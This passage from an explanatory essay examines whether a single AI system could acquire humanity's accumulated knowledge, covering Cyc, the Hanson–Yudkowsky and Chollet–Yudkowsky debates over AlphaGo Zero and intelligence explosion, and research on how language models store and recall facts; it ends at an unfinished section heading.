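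Getting answers quickly proved harder than Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected. In 1987 they had guessed that intelligence would need no sophisticated new method for controlling reasoning. Cyc ended up with more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, one of which looks up whether one place lies inside another. The general-purpose reasoner ran out of time on over a million queries in a row, and Lenat's team eventually switched it off. Lenat could reply that each module is knowledge about how to reason, but the original estimate of the labour hardly allowed for writing such modules.

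### Forty years of entries

By 1995, when the project became the company Cycorp, Lenat reported 100 person-years of labour and about a million assertions. He expected Cyc to start learning by reading around then. Lenat and Marcus put the labour at 2,000 person-years by 2023, and Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the totals at about 30 million assertions and $200 million in spending. These figures are ten times the labour and four times the money in the 1987 plan, before adjusting for inflation.

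These figures also show how little the work sped up. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, the first million assertions took about 12 minutes each and the remaining 29 million about eight minutes each. The calculation is rough, because it counts time spent on software as well as on data entry. But if Cyc had begun to learn by reading, the time per assertion should have fallen by far more than a third.

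Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed kept changing. *Cyc: toward programs with common sense* (Lenat, Guha and colleagues, 1990) set a target of about 100 million axioms. In WIRED's *CYC-O*, the interviewer pointed out that Lenat's estimate of the rules needed had gone from one million to two million and then to four million. "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are," Lenat answered, and said that Cyc would need another 20 to 40 million things over the next decade.

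Cyc found paying uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that helped doctors find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to explain each match. In another project with the clinic, Cyc took statistical links between mutations and diseases and searched for a chain of causes behind each one. A chain leading to early osteoporosis, for instance, might also predict slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in patients' records. US government agencies supplied about half of Cycorp's revenue in the decade after 1996, partly for work on terrorism.

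Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland Clinic work had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that Cyc already contained 95% of the assertions it used to answer the clinic's questions. If so, this is decent evidence for the breadth hypothesis, since general knowledge entered for no particular purpose proved useful in a specialist field. Outsiders could not easily check such claims. Gary Marcus, who later wrote the 2023 paper with Lenat, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do.

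### Why it did not learn to read

Lenat's usual explanation was that Cyc still contained too little knowledge. In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus add that Cyc often didn't understand ordinary English well enough, and suggest using language models to help. When Cycorp's staff asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, the formula looked right at first glance, but it had the date touching the object. Lenat and Marcus still thought that repairing such drafts might be easier than getting Cyc to translate open-ended English unaided. Cyc had therefore still not reached the step that Lenat had expected in the mid-1990s.

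The explanation that Cyc had too little content is hard to test, because Lenat could raise the required size whenever Cyc reached it without learning to read. Lenat and Feigenbaum had insisted that AI should advance by experiments that could prove its hypotheses wrong. By that standard, the first million assertions were a fair test of the prediction, and it failed. The failure doesn't settle whether the problem was the amount of content or the method.

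In one of its early mistakes, Cyc inferred that a melted bronze statue was still a statue, because the staff had entered the fact that bronze is still bronze when it melts. A defender would say Cyc just lacked a fact about statues, while a critic would say that "statue" was only a label in Cyc, connected to other labels, and that there would always be another missing fact.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith criticized a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He argued that what a representation means depends on how a system uses it and on the situation the system is in. If that is right, nobody can collect knowledge first and find uses for it later. Microtheories address part of this objection because they let the same sentence be true in one situation and false in another. But people have to write the microtheories too, and Cyc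 had little contact with any situation except through what they typed.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

The economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc in *I Heart Cyc* (2008), during a debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one AI system could suddenly leap far ahead of everyone else. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible: architecture (the design of the system) is overrated, and AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. This view matters to the weak form of the breadth argument because, if intelligence is mostly accumulated content, the owner of a brilliant new design still has to acquire that content and so gains only a limited lead. Hanson later compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right, and which no grand theory could suddenly make vastly better. He admitted that Cyc seemed to hold only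 a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky replied that almost everything in Cyc was "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random label and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with perhaps some counting and simple logic. He said Cyc also lacked abilities such as reasoning with probabilities, sensing and acting. He noted that a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson answered that random labels would wreck a person's conversation too, and that computers already do many things that chimpanzees can't.

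The label test is weaker than it looks, because Cyc can still get from the first step to the smile if the labels are consistent, even though a human reader can no longer see what the symbols are about. The chimpanzee is a better argument, because it shows that content is useless without a mind suited to taking it in. But content still matters, since Strain's men in Darien had the right kind of brain and nearly starved because they lacked local knowledge.

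Hanson also predicted that if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge. They didn't. The systems that acquired broad common sense were language models, which learned it from text, although Lenat and Feigenbaum had included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of the field's vain hopes. Hanson was right that content matters enormously, but a better architecture let machines take it in without a hand-written start.

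### The size of the stock

Counting assertions is a poor way to measure common sense, because a modest number of assertions can imply a vast number of facts. Cyc would have needed something like 100 million rules to state separately that each of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing is different from each of the others. Its builders instead entered the standard biological classification, plus one rule that two groups share no members unless one falls within the other.

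At 100 bytes each, Cyc's 30 million assertions fill three gigabytes, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3's weights take up. Cyc therefore doesn't support the idea that common sense is too big for one system to hold. The obstacle was the labor of entering it, and 2,000 person-years were not enough to enter even all the knowledge that most adults share, let alone what specialists know. Some of it may also be tacit knowledge that nobody can write down, since Lenat and Marcus doubt that even English can fully express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Premise 2 looks right for a system that depends on people to write in everything it knows, but the premise is that no system could acquire the stock by any route.

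## AlphaGo Zero and the dispute over Chollet's 2017 essay

A machine can also work things out for itself. In October 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. A few weeks later François Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argued that no machine could suddenly leave humanity behind, largely because human intelligence is mostly in civilization rather than in brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the essay and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero.

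### Chollet's argument

In an intelligence explosion, a machine slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, and the process repeats until machines far surpass any human. Chollet begins his case against this with the "no free lunch" theorem, the mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist and that every mind is specialized. In his example, an octopus is specialized for living as an octopus, and a human brain placed in its body might not last more than a few days, because a human brain comes wired for hands and a mouth.

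Chollet also argues that brains need the right surroundings. He says children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence, though he admits the evidence is scarce. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. People with extremely high IQs don't take over the world or solve its great open problems, so he thinks circumstances limit them more than brainpower does.

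Most of what people call intelligence is therefore external, stored in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. Civilization may eventually produce a machine more intelligent than one person, but that machine could not build one more intelligent than itself, "no more than any of us can". It would only contribute to a collective process, in which slower parts would soon hold back any part that sped up.

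Chollet thus accepts premise 1 and uses it to argue that no machine could quickly surpass humanity, though he doesn't deny that a machine could match a person. The breadth argument depends most on the inference that because humans needed a shared store of knowledge, a machine will need one too.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's method. A neural network takes the position and the recent moves and outputs a probability *p* for each possible move and a number *v*, between −1 and 1, that estimates who will win. Neither output is useful until the network has been trained.

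Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of possible moves from the current position, and at every step it takes the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*T* / (1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that tried this move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is how often simulations have tried it, *T* is how often they have tried any move from this position, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but simulations have rarely tried. If *c* is 1, *P* is 0.1 and *T* is 100, an untried move gets a bonus of 1, which falls to about 0.1 after nine tries. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the averages for the moves that led there. After the simulations, the program chooses which move to play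 according to how often they tried each one.

At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

where *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *π* is the probability that the search gave each move. (A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.) The first part rewards the network for predicting the winner, and the second for giving each move the probability that the search gave it. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, the network is always imitating a somewhat stronger player. Once it has improved, the next search is stronger too.

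AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

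Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals learn, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It was oddly slow to understand "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

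AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which took more computation than the short period suggests. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so if a game lasts around 200 moves, the games add up to more than 12 years of playing time. Finishing them in three days would require running about 1,500 at once. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* notes that Google's immense computing power was still key. A person who played ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play as many.

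### Why Yudkowsky thought this broke the argument

Human Go is a small example of cumulative culture. Players learn from recorded games and stronger opponents, and Yudkowsky points out that even the most talented person, reinventing the game alone, could not expect to beat a professional of the lowest rank. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games or opponents, so people's dependence on this shared knowledge did not show that every system needs it. Yudkowsky asks why an "AGI Zero" couldn't overtake people in the same way at reasoning well or doing science. He adds that humanity had no teacher either, since "we didn't learn from aliens."

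AlphaGo Zero works as a reply to the general inference, because one case is enough to show that a machine may not need what people needed. But it did have some knowledge built in. Silver and colleagues list the exact rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. Researchers had also spent decades developing the learning methods, the chips and the type of network, which came from image recognition. AlphaGo Zero therefore depended on what people knew about building learning machines, though not on what they knew about how to play Go well. Chollet could fairly say that civilization built it. Even so, once it existed, this one system took only days to produce a better body of knowledge about Go than people had accumulated over thousands of years.

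### No free lunch in a world with patterns

Yudkowsky's answer to the no-free-lunch theorem uses coin flips. Suppose every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely. After two heads, the sequences HHH and HHT are still equally likely, so predicting heads is no better than predicting tails. The same is true after a thousand heads in a row. Nobody could learn from experience in such a world, but in the real world a thousand heads in a row are good evidence that the coin is biased.

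A simple method that learns from such evidence is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

This estimate starts at one half and reaches 1,001/1,002 after a thousand heads. The rule assumes nothing about which way the coin leans, so it can learn any bias. A person is more general and will notice that HTHTHTHT alternates, while the rule's estimate stays close to one half. Solomonoff induction is more general still. It is an idealized method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No ordinary computer could carry it out in full.

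Generality of this kind is only a small disadvantage in a world without patterns. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips compressed with Laplace's rule would take up about 1,004 bits on average instead of 1,000. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the theorem implies almost nothing about how general a mind can be in a structured world.

Chollet's observation that known minds are specialized does not depend on the theorem, and it is somewhat persuasive. Coin predictors can be ranked neatly, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that real minds don't fit on a single scale, and that even the most capable AI systems should be expected to fail at some seemingly obvious tasks. Still, a specialty can be very wide. People have walked on the Moon, though nothing in their evolution prepared them for it. Yudkowsky's answer to the problem of the octopus's body is to give people a console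 and an octopus-like robot, or to let them write machine-learning software to control the arms.

### Feral children, geniuses and a chess crowd

Yudkowsky compares feral children to animals that grow up in the dark. The visual cortex doesn't develop properly without light, but that doesn't mean light contains its design. The visual cortex evolved to develop in the presence of light, and children's brains likewise evolved to develop around other people. Feral children therefore don't show how much of human intelligence comes from culture. They have also usually suffered severe neglect, so they are worse evidence than Strain's men, who were healthy adults with ordinary upbringings when they entered the forest.

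The argument from high IQs assumes that the range of human ability is a guide to what lies beyond it. Yudkowsky replies that all people have nearly the same design. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Natural selection could hardly build a complex ability that so few people had in full, so complex abilities must be nearly universal, and Einstein's brain can't have contained much machinery that others lack. Nor was his brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. The modest worldly power of geniuses therefore sets no limit on machines that differ from people by that much, though this argument doesn't show that such machines would be powerful.

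The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position that same December. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals a profound influence on history. But he thought simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate science. This seems right, and it shifts the question from how clever one mind is to how fast many minds could work.

Yudkowsky also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters. He infers that people combine their thinking inefficiently, so a machine wouldn't need the brainpower of a thousand people to outdo a thousand people. This is a fair point about crowds that have to agree on each move, but it has less bearing on a civilization, which gains most by letting people work on different things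 and keep the results. Kasparov also drew on the shared store of knowledge, having studied other people's chess since childhood. The game shows that one person used that store better than a crowd did, and AlphaGo Zero is much better evidence that a system can do without it.

### Go's free data

The best answer to Yudkowsky is that Go is unusually easy to learn without help. *Limits to Learning*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, draws on Henrich's work to argue that data limits intelligence of any kind, and that AlphaGo Zero could surpass humans because self-play "provided virtually unlimited data". A program that knows the rules of Go can simulate the game perfectly. With very little computation, it can work out exactly what follows from any move and determine for certain who has won. Most real-world subjects have no simulator this fast and accurate, and no test of success this certain.

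The essay supports the point with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the performance of neural networks of different sizes. A common form for language models is

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Enlarging the network shrinks only the middle term. If *D* is fixed, the error never falls below *E* + *B*/*D*^*b*, however large the network becomes. In Go, a program with more computing time can simply produce more data. In medicine or politics, somebody has to go and get it.

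AlphaGo Zero needed the simulator even after it had finished learning. Silver and colleagues rated the players on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. With search, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. The network alone, choosing whichever move it rated most probable, scored 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength therefore came from simulating the consequences of possible moves, which it could do because it had the exact rules.

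*Limits to Learning* overstates its thesis. It asserts that individual chimpanzees and humans differ little or not at all in intelligence, and that a cat's brain could probably be as good a language model as GPT-4 if someone could set its connections directly. Neither claim has much support. One commenter objected that intelligence is partly a matter of how fast one learns, and that the amount of trial and error needed depends on the task. The essay's author conceded that for a few tasks, such as predicting how the planets move, people had found a method that works quite generally.

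Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this answer. He accepted that every learner needs some experience, but denied that it must need a large amount, or "three decades instead of three days". How much experience a machine needs, and how quickly it can get it, are empirical questions whose answers differ by field.

### Which fields resemble Go

Mathematics comes close. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. It can check as many attempts as a machine produces, and a wrong attempt harms nobody. But mathematics has no opponent that automatically supplies problems of the right difficulty, and a checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and says that human researchers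 still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The language models behind such results also learned from human writing, unlike AlphaGo Zero.

Programming is similar where tests can show whether the code works. According to Summify's summary of a podcast interview with Chollet, he attributes the success of AI coding agents largely to such checkable rewards. But tests are less reliable than the rules of Go, since a program can pass them all and still not do what its users need.

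When Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program in *AlphaGo Zero*, they hoped to apply similar techniques to other "structured problems", including protein folding, energy use and new materials. DeepMind's AlphaFold later made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins, but it learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades. This partly supports both sides of the dispute, because AlphaFold got more out of the data than people had, but needed people to gather it first.

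Fields where answers come only from observing the world are much less like Go. To learn whether a drug prevents strokes, a doctor has to wait to see whether patients have them. The effects of the slow poison in manioc also took time to appear. A system that already understood the chemistry might need fewer trials, but it could not run five million of them in three days. Learning to run a company or govern a country is even harder, because conditions change in the meantime and a failed experiment can be ruinous.

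AlphaGo Zero is therefore a counterexample to the idea that every machine must inherit a shared store of knowledge. But it gives little reason to expect the same speed in fields without an accurate simulator that takes little compute to run. The weak form of the breadth argument therefore remains reasonably plausible for much of science and most of practical life.

### From human evolution to the speed of AI progress

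Even if Henrich is right about how people became capable, machines may not become capable the same way. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that humans needed to learn from one another because large brains require disproportionately more resources and lives are short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resources a brain needs equal the square of the number of things it must learn to do. One brain that makes 100 discoveries alone needs 10,000 units. If 100 brains make one discovery each, and each needs two more units of capacity to copy the rest, they need 9 units of resources apiece, or 900 in all. But if resources rise only in proportion to capacity, as Shah thinks they roughly do for computers, the lone learner needs 100 units and the group needs 300. Machines also need not die and be replaced by ones that start learning from scratch.

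Shah still expects AI systems to learn from people in practice, because that lets them use knowledge people already have. He argues only that they don't have to learn this way. His argument weakens the step from premise 1 to premise 2, but it doesn't remove the need to collect data.

People have drawn opposite conclusions about how fast AI will improve from the same account of human origins. Some reason that humans took off because evolution happened to produce the right combination of individual and social learning, and that AI developers might stumble on something comparable. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* argues that if ability comes from a huge system of tools and culture, improving one component won't cause explosive growth in the whole system. For example, a million times as many software designers would soon run short of hardware and energy. Vinding quotes the technologist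 Ramez Naam, who observed in 2010 that Intel had long used its own chips to design faster ones without any runaway growth.

Neither inference is strong. Human evolution is a single case, and Intel relied on human engineers, while the disagreement is about what happens when machines do that work too. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. By Amdahl's law, this assumes that about 2% of the work can't be sped up. If the share were 20%, progress would speed up by less than a factor of five. The dispute depends on numbers like this, which neither Henrich's history nor AlphaGo Zero provides.

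*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a related point about the time between one generation of AI and the next. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If every generation takes at least a month, perhaps because manufacturing chips or running experiments takes time, growth can still be very fast but can't become infinite in a finite time.

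Opinion on an intelligence explosion remains split. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could trigger one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to building their successors, but with enough friction to keep progress closer to linear. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automated AI research would not be enough for superintelligence across all domains.

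### What Chollet has argued since

Chollet still makes the essay's argument about bottlenecks. In the podcast clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says that it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

Chollet denied in his 2017 essay that general intelligence exists, but he now treats it as the ability to deal with novelty, and looks for it in individual systems. He told Patel in 2024 that he would change his mind about language models if he saw enough cases of a model adapting on the fly to a task unlike anything in its training data. In the abstract for a talk the next year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, had "plateaued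 on true generalization". The Decoder reported that he has compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

This later view fits badly with premise 3. Chollet also no longer treats AGI as remote. According to Summify's summary, he predicts it will arrive by 2030.

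## Language models: knowledge stored in the weights

Language models acquired much of their common sense by reading, as Lenat had hoped Cyc would. A single model can now answer questions about contract law, liver enzymes and the films of minor actors. Language models are therefore the most direct test of premise 2, that no single system could hold or acquire a stock of knowledge like humanity's. The result depends on how much knowledge the weights can hold and how reliably a model can retrieve it.

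### Why predicting text stores facts

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle." The network receives the words up to "of" and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its error is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct token. A network that has learned only grammar can predict that a city's name comes next. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 cities, its error is about 10 bits. A network that has also learned where the Space Needle is could give "Seattle" a probability of 90%, which would reduce the error to about 0.15 bits.

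Grammar can't close that gap, because "The Space Needle is in the city of Denver" is equally good English. The error shrinks only if the weights link the tower with Seattle, and each text that mentions both strengthens that link slightly. Training reinforces whatever improves the predictions, whether or not it is a fact, so the network also learns popular falsehoods. It learns a spelling rule that helps with millions of sentences long before it learns a fact that helps with three, if it ever learns that fact.

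### One fact inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the position's list, so information about each position builds up from layer to layer.

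Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, do most of the remembering. Such a block computes

FF(*x*) = Σ *f*(*kᵢ* · *x*) *vᵢ*.

Here *x* is the list of numbers at one position, and *kᵢ* and *vᵢ* are lists of weights. The product *kᵢ* · *x* measures how well *x* matches the "key" *kᵢ*. The function *f* replaces negative results with zero, so a key that doesn't match contributes nothing. A key that matches adds its "value" *vᵢ* to the total. Geva and colleagues showed people the passages that most strongly activated particular keys in a 16-layer model, and the readers found recognizable patterns. Keys in the lower layers tended to match specific words, such as "substitutes" at the end of a passage, while keys in the upper layers tended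 to match subjects, such as television shows.

A second paper from Geva's group, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), traced how a model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", attention in the early layers carries information from "Space" to "Needle", so the numbers there represent a landmark rather than a sewing tool. Feed-forward blocks at that position then add information that training has linked with the landmark, including Seattle. The words "is in the city of" shape the numbers at the last position, where the model has to predict a city. Attention in the later layers copies the matching item to that position, and the model gives "Seattle" a high probability.

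Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had already tried to find where such facts sit, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They scrambled the numbers for the subject of a sentence, so that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, lost the answer. Then they restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, had a large effect. Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts there. If *W* is the table of weights that turns a matched key *k* into a value, they replaced it with

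*W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ,

choosing *u* so that *u*ᵀ*k* equals 1 and *u*ᵀ times most other keys is close to 0. The new table returns the new value *v*\* for this key and hardly changes the rest. With one such edit they moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the model kept to the new location when they reworded the prompt.

Later work has weakened this apparent proof that each fact is stored in a specific place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing the layer where tracing locates a fact is almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing* that edited models also often fail to update related facts. A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower had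 moved to Rome would stop listing it among the sights of France, but an edited model might not.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) studied how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They confirmed that early feed-forward blocks do the lookup, but they could not break it down into steps that each made sense separately. Recalling each athlete involved many units, which also helped recall many other athletes. Models also seem to recall facts by adding up contributions from several of their parts. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) asked a model which country the Colosseum is in. Some components favored things connected with the Colosseum and others favored countries in general, and the model answered Italy because both groups favored it.

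The key-value account is therefore still a rough description of where most of the lookup happens, but it is less useful for locating a particular fact. Nobody can yet read a model's knowledge directly from its weights, as one could read Cyc's assertions, so researchers have to test a model to find out how much it has stored.

### How many bits fit

Real text is a poor test of a model's storage capacity, because nobody can tell which answers the model stored and which it worked out from something else. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Software turned these attributes into sentences, with 50 templates for each attribute. In a typical biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton and worked at Meta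 Platforms.

Since the attributes are random, a model can't infer them, and we can calculate exactly how much it has to learn. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers (which determine the working city) and two genders. These give about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so one person's details amount to 47.6 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses this figure in its repeat of the experiment. A model that goes from a 1-in-200 guess to near certainty about someone's birth city has gained about 7.6 bits (log₂ 200). Adding up these gains over everyone in the data and dividing by the number of weights gives the capacity in bits per weight.

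Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many sizes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight if they had seen each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if they had seen it 100 times. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 after training made no difference. Mixing a lot of junk text into the training data could cut the amount of useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20, but labeling the good texts with the name of their website restored much of it.

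Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure with simpler data. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorized them. As the amount of data grew, memorization rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. When the models learned from ordinary text instead, they memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less about each passage and relied more on general patterns. The full study covered hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights.

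It isn't surprising that the two figures differ. A model only has to reproduce what came next to continue a random string, but to answer from a biography it has to connect an attribute to a name through many different wordings. The figure also depends on the network and how it was trained. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the random-data test for its own small transformers, using random labels, and got only about 0.78 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses obscure facts to estimate undisclosed model sizes, works with a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

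At 2 bits per weight, GPT-3 could hold about 44 gigabytes of knowledge, an eighth of the 350 gigabytes its weights take up. A model with a trillion weights could hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes.

### A person's billion bits

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated that a person's long-term memory holds roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. If that estimate is right, the trillion-weight model could hold 2,000 times as much.

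Earlier estimates of human memory capacity started from the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, which Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* puts at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. Merkle notes that this method is unreliable, because the brain is highly redundant and nobody knows how many synapses contribute to memory. Landauer instead used experiments in which people studied text, pictures or other material and later took a test. Their scores above chance could be converted into bits, and they retained about 2 bits per second, almost regardless of the material. At that rate, a person would take in about 3 billion bits over seventy years of waking hours, minus whatever they forget.

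The 250 gigabytes is the most a model could store, and it would reach that only if it saw every fact about 1,000 times and had nothing else to learn. Landauer instead estimated what people actually take in over a lifetime, which may be far below what a brain could hold. On the test, picking a previously seen photograph out of a pair counts as at most one bit, even if the person could describe the photograph in detail. The estimate also leaves out most of the knowledge involved in riding a bicycle or recognizing a voice on the phone.

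The ranking reverses if one counts hardware in both cases. At one bit per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold 50 times as much as the trillion-weight model. The comparison is therefore suggestive at best, and comparing which questions people and models can answer is more informative.

### Knowledge that a model holds but can't use

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. In an earlier experiment with similar invented people, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on a single version of each biography, which it learned to recite. They then taught it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, and it got almost everything wrong. When the training data contained several versions of each biography, with varied wording and sentence order, the model answered nearly all of the questions correctly. With only one version, it had apparently tied each attribute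 to the preceding sentences rather than to the person's name.

A language model can recall a fact in one direction but fail to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of about 1,000 celebrities and, in separate questions, to name the celebrity given a parent. It named the parent correctly 79% of the time but the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They also trained models on invented facts that appeared in one direction only, and the models did no better than chance when tested in the other direction. This fits the key-value account, since training on a text that begins with "Tom Cruise" changes what the model retrieves for that name and needn't change what it retrieves for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

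It is unclear how much of this problem remains in the models of late 2026. The Pfeiffer question is no longer a useful test, because the paper made Pfeiffer well known as Tom Cruise's mother. Golovneva and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on reversed text reduces the problem. A model that writes out its reasoning can also work around it by listing likely actors and checking the mother of each. This works less well when the person it is looking for is one of 50,000 dentists rather than a film star.

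Language models used to have serious trouble combining facts. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 models on questions that combine two facts. Even when the models answered both parts correctly, they got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time, and larger models did not close the gap. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer helped a great deal, and current models routinely do this before answering hard questions.

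Models have also improved at chaining facts without writing out their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026) tested models on two-fact questions, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60% of these right and 34% of three-fact questions. Every model tested was close to chance on four-fact questions.

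Researchers at Anthropic watched one such chain inside an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Texas appeared first and then helped to produce "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore combined two stored facts and had not merely remembered a sentence about Dallas and Austin. (Whether facts joined in this way add up to a coherent model of the world is a further question, which experiments with taxi routes and planetary orbits address.)

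*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* gives separate evidence that storing knowledge and using it are different abilities. Its experiments used transformers that run each input through the same layers several times. The repetition did not increase the number of bits the weights could hold, but it made the models better at tasks that require combining facts.

### Rare facts

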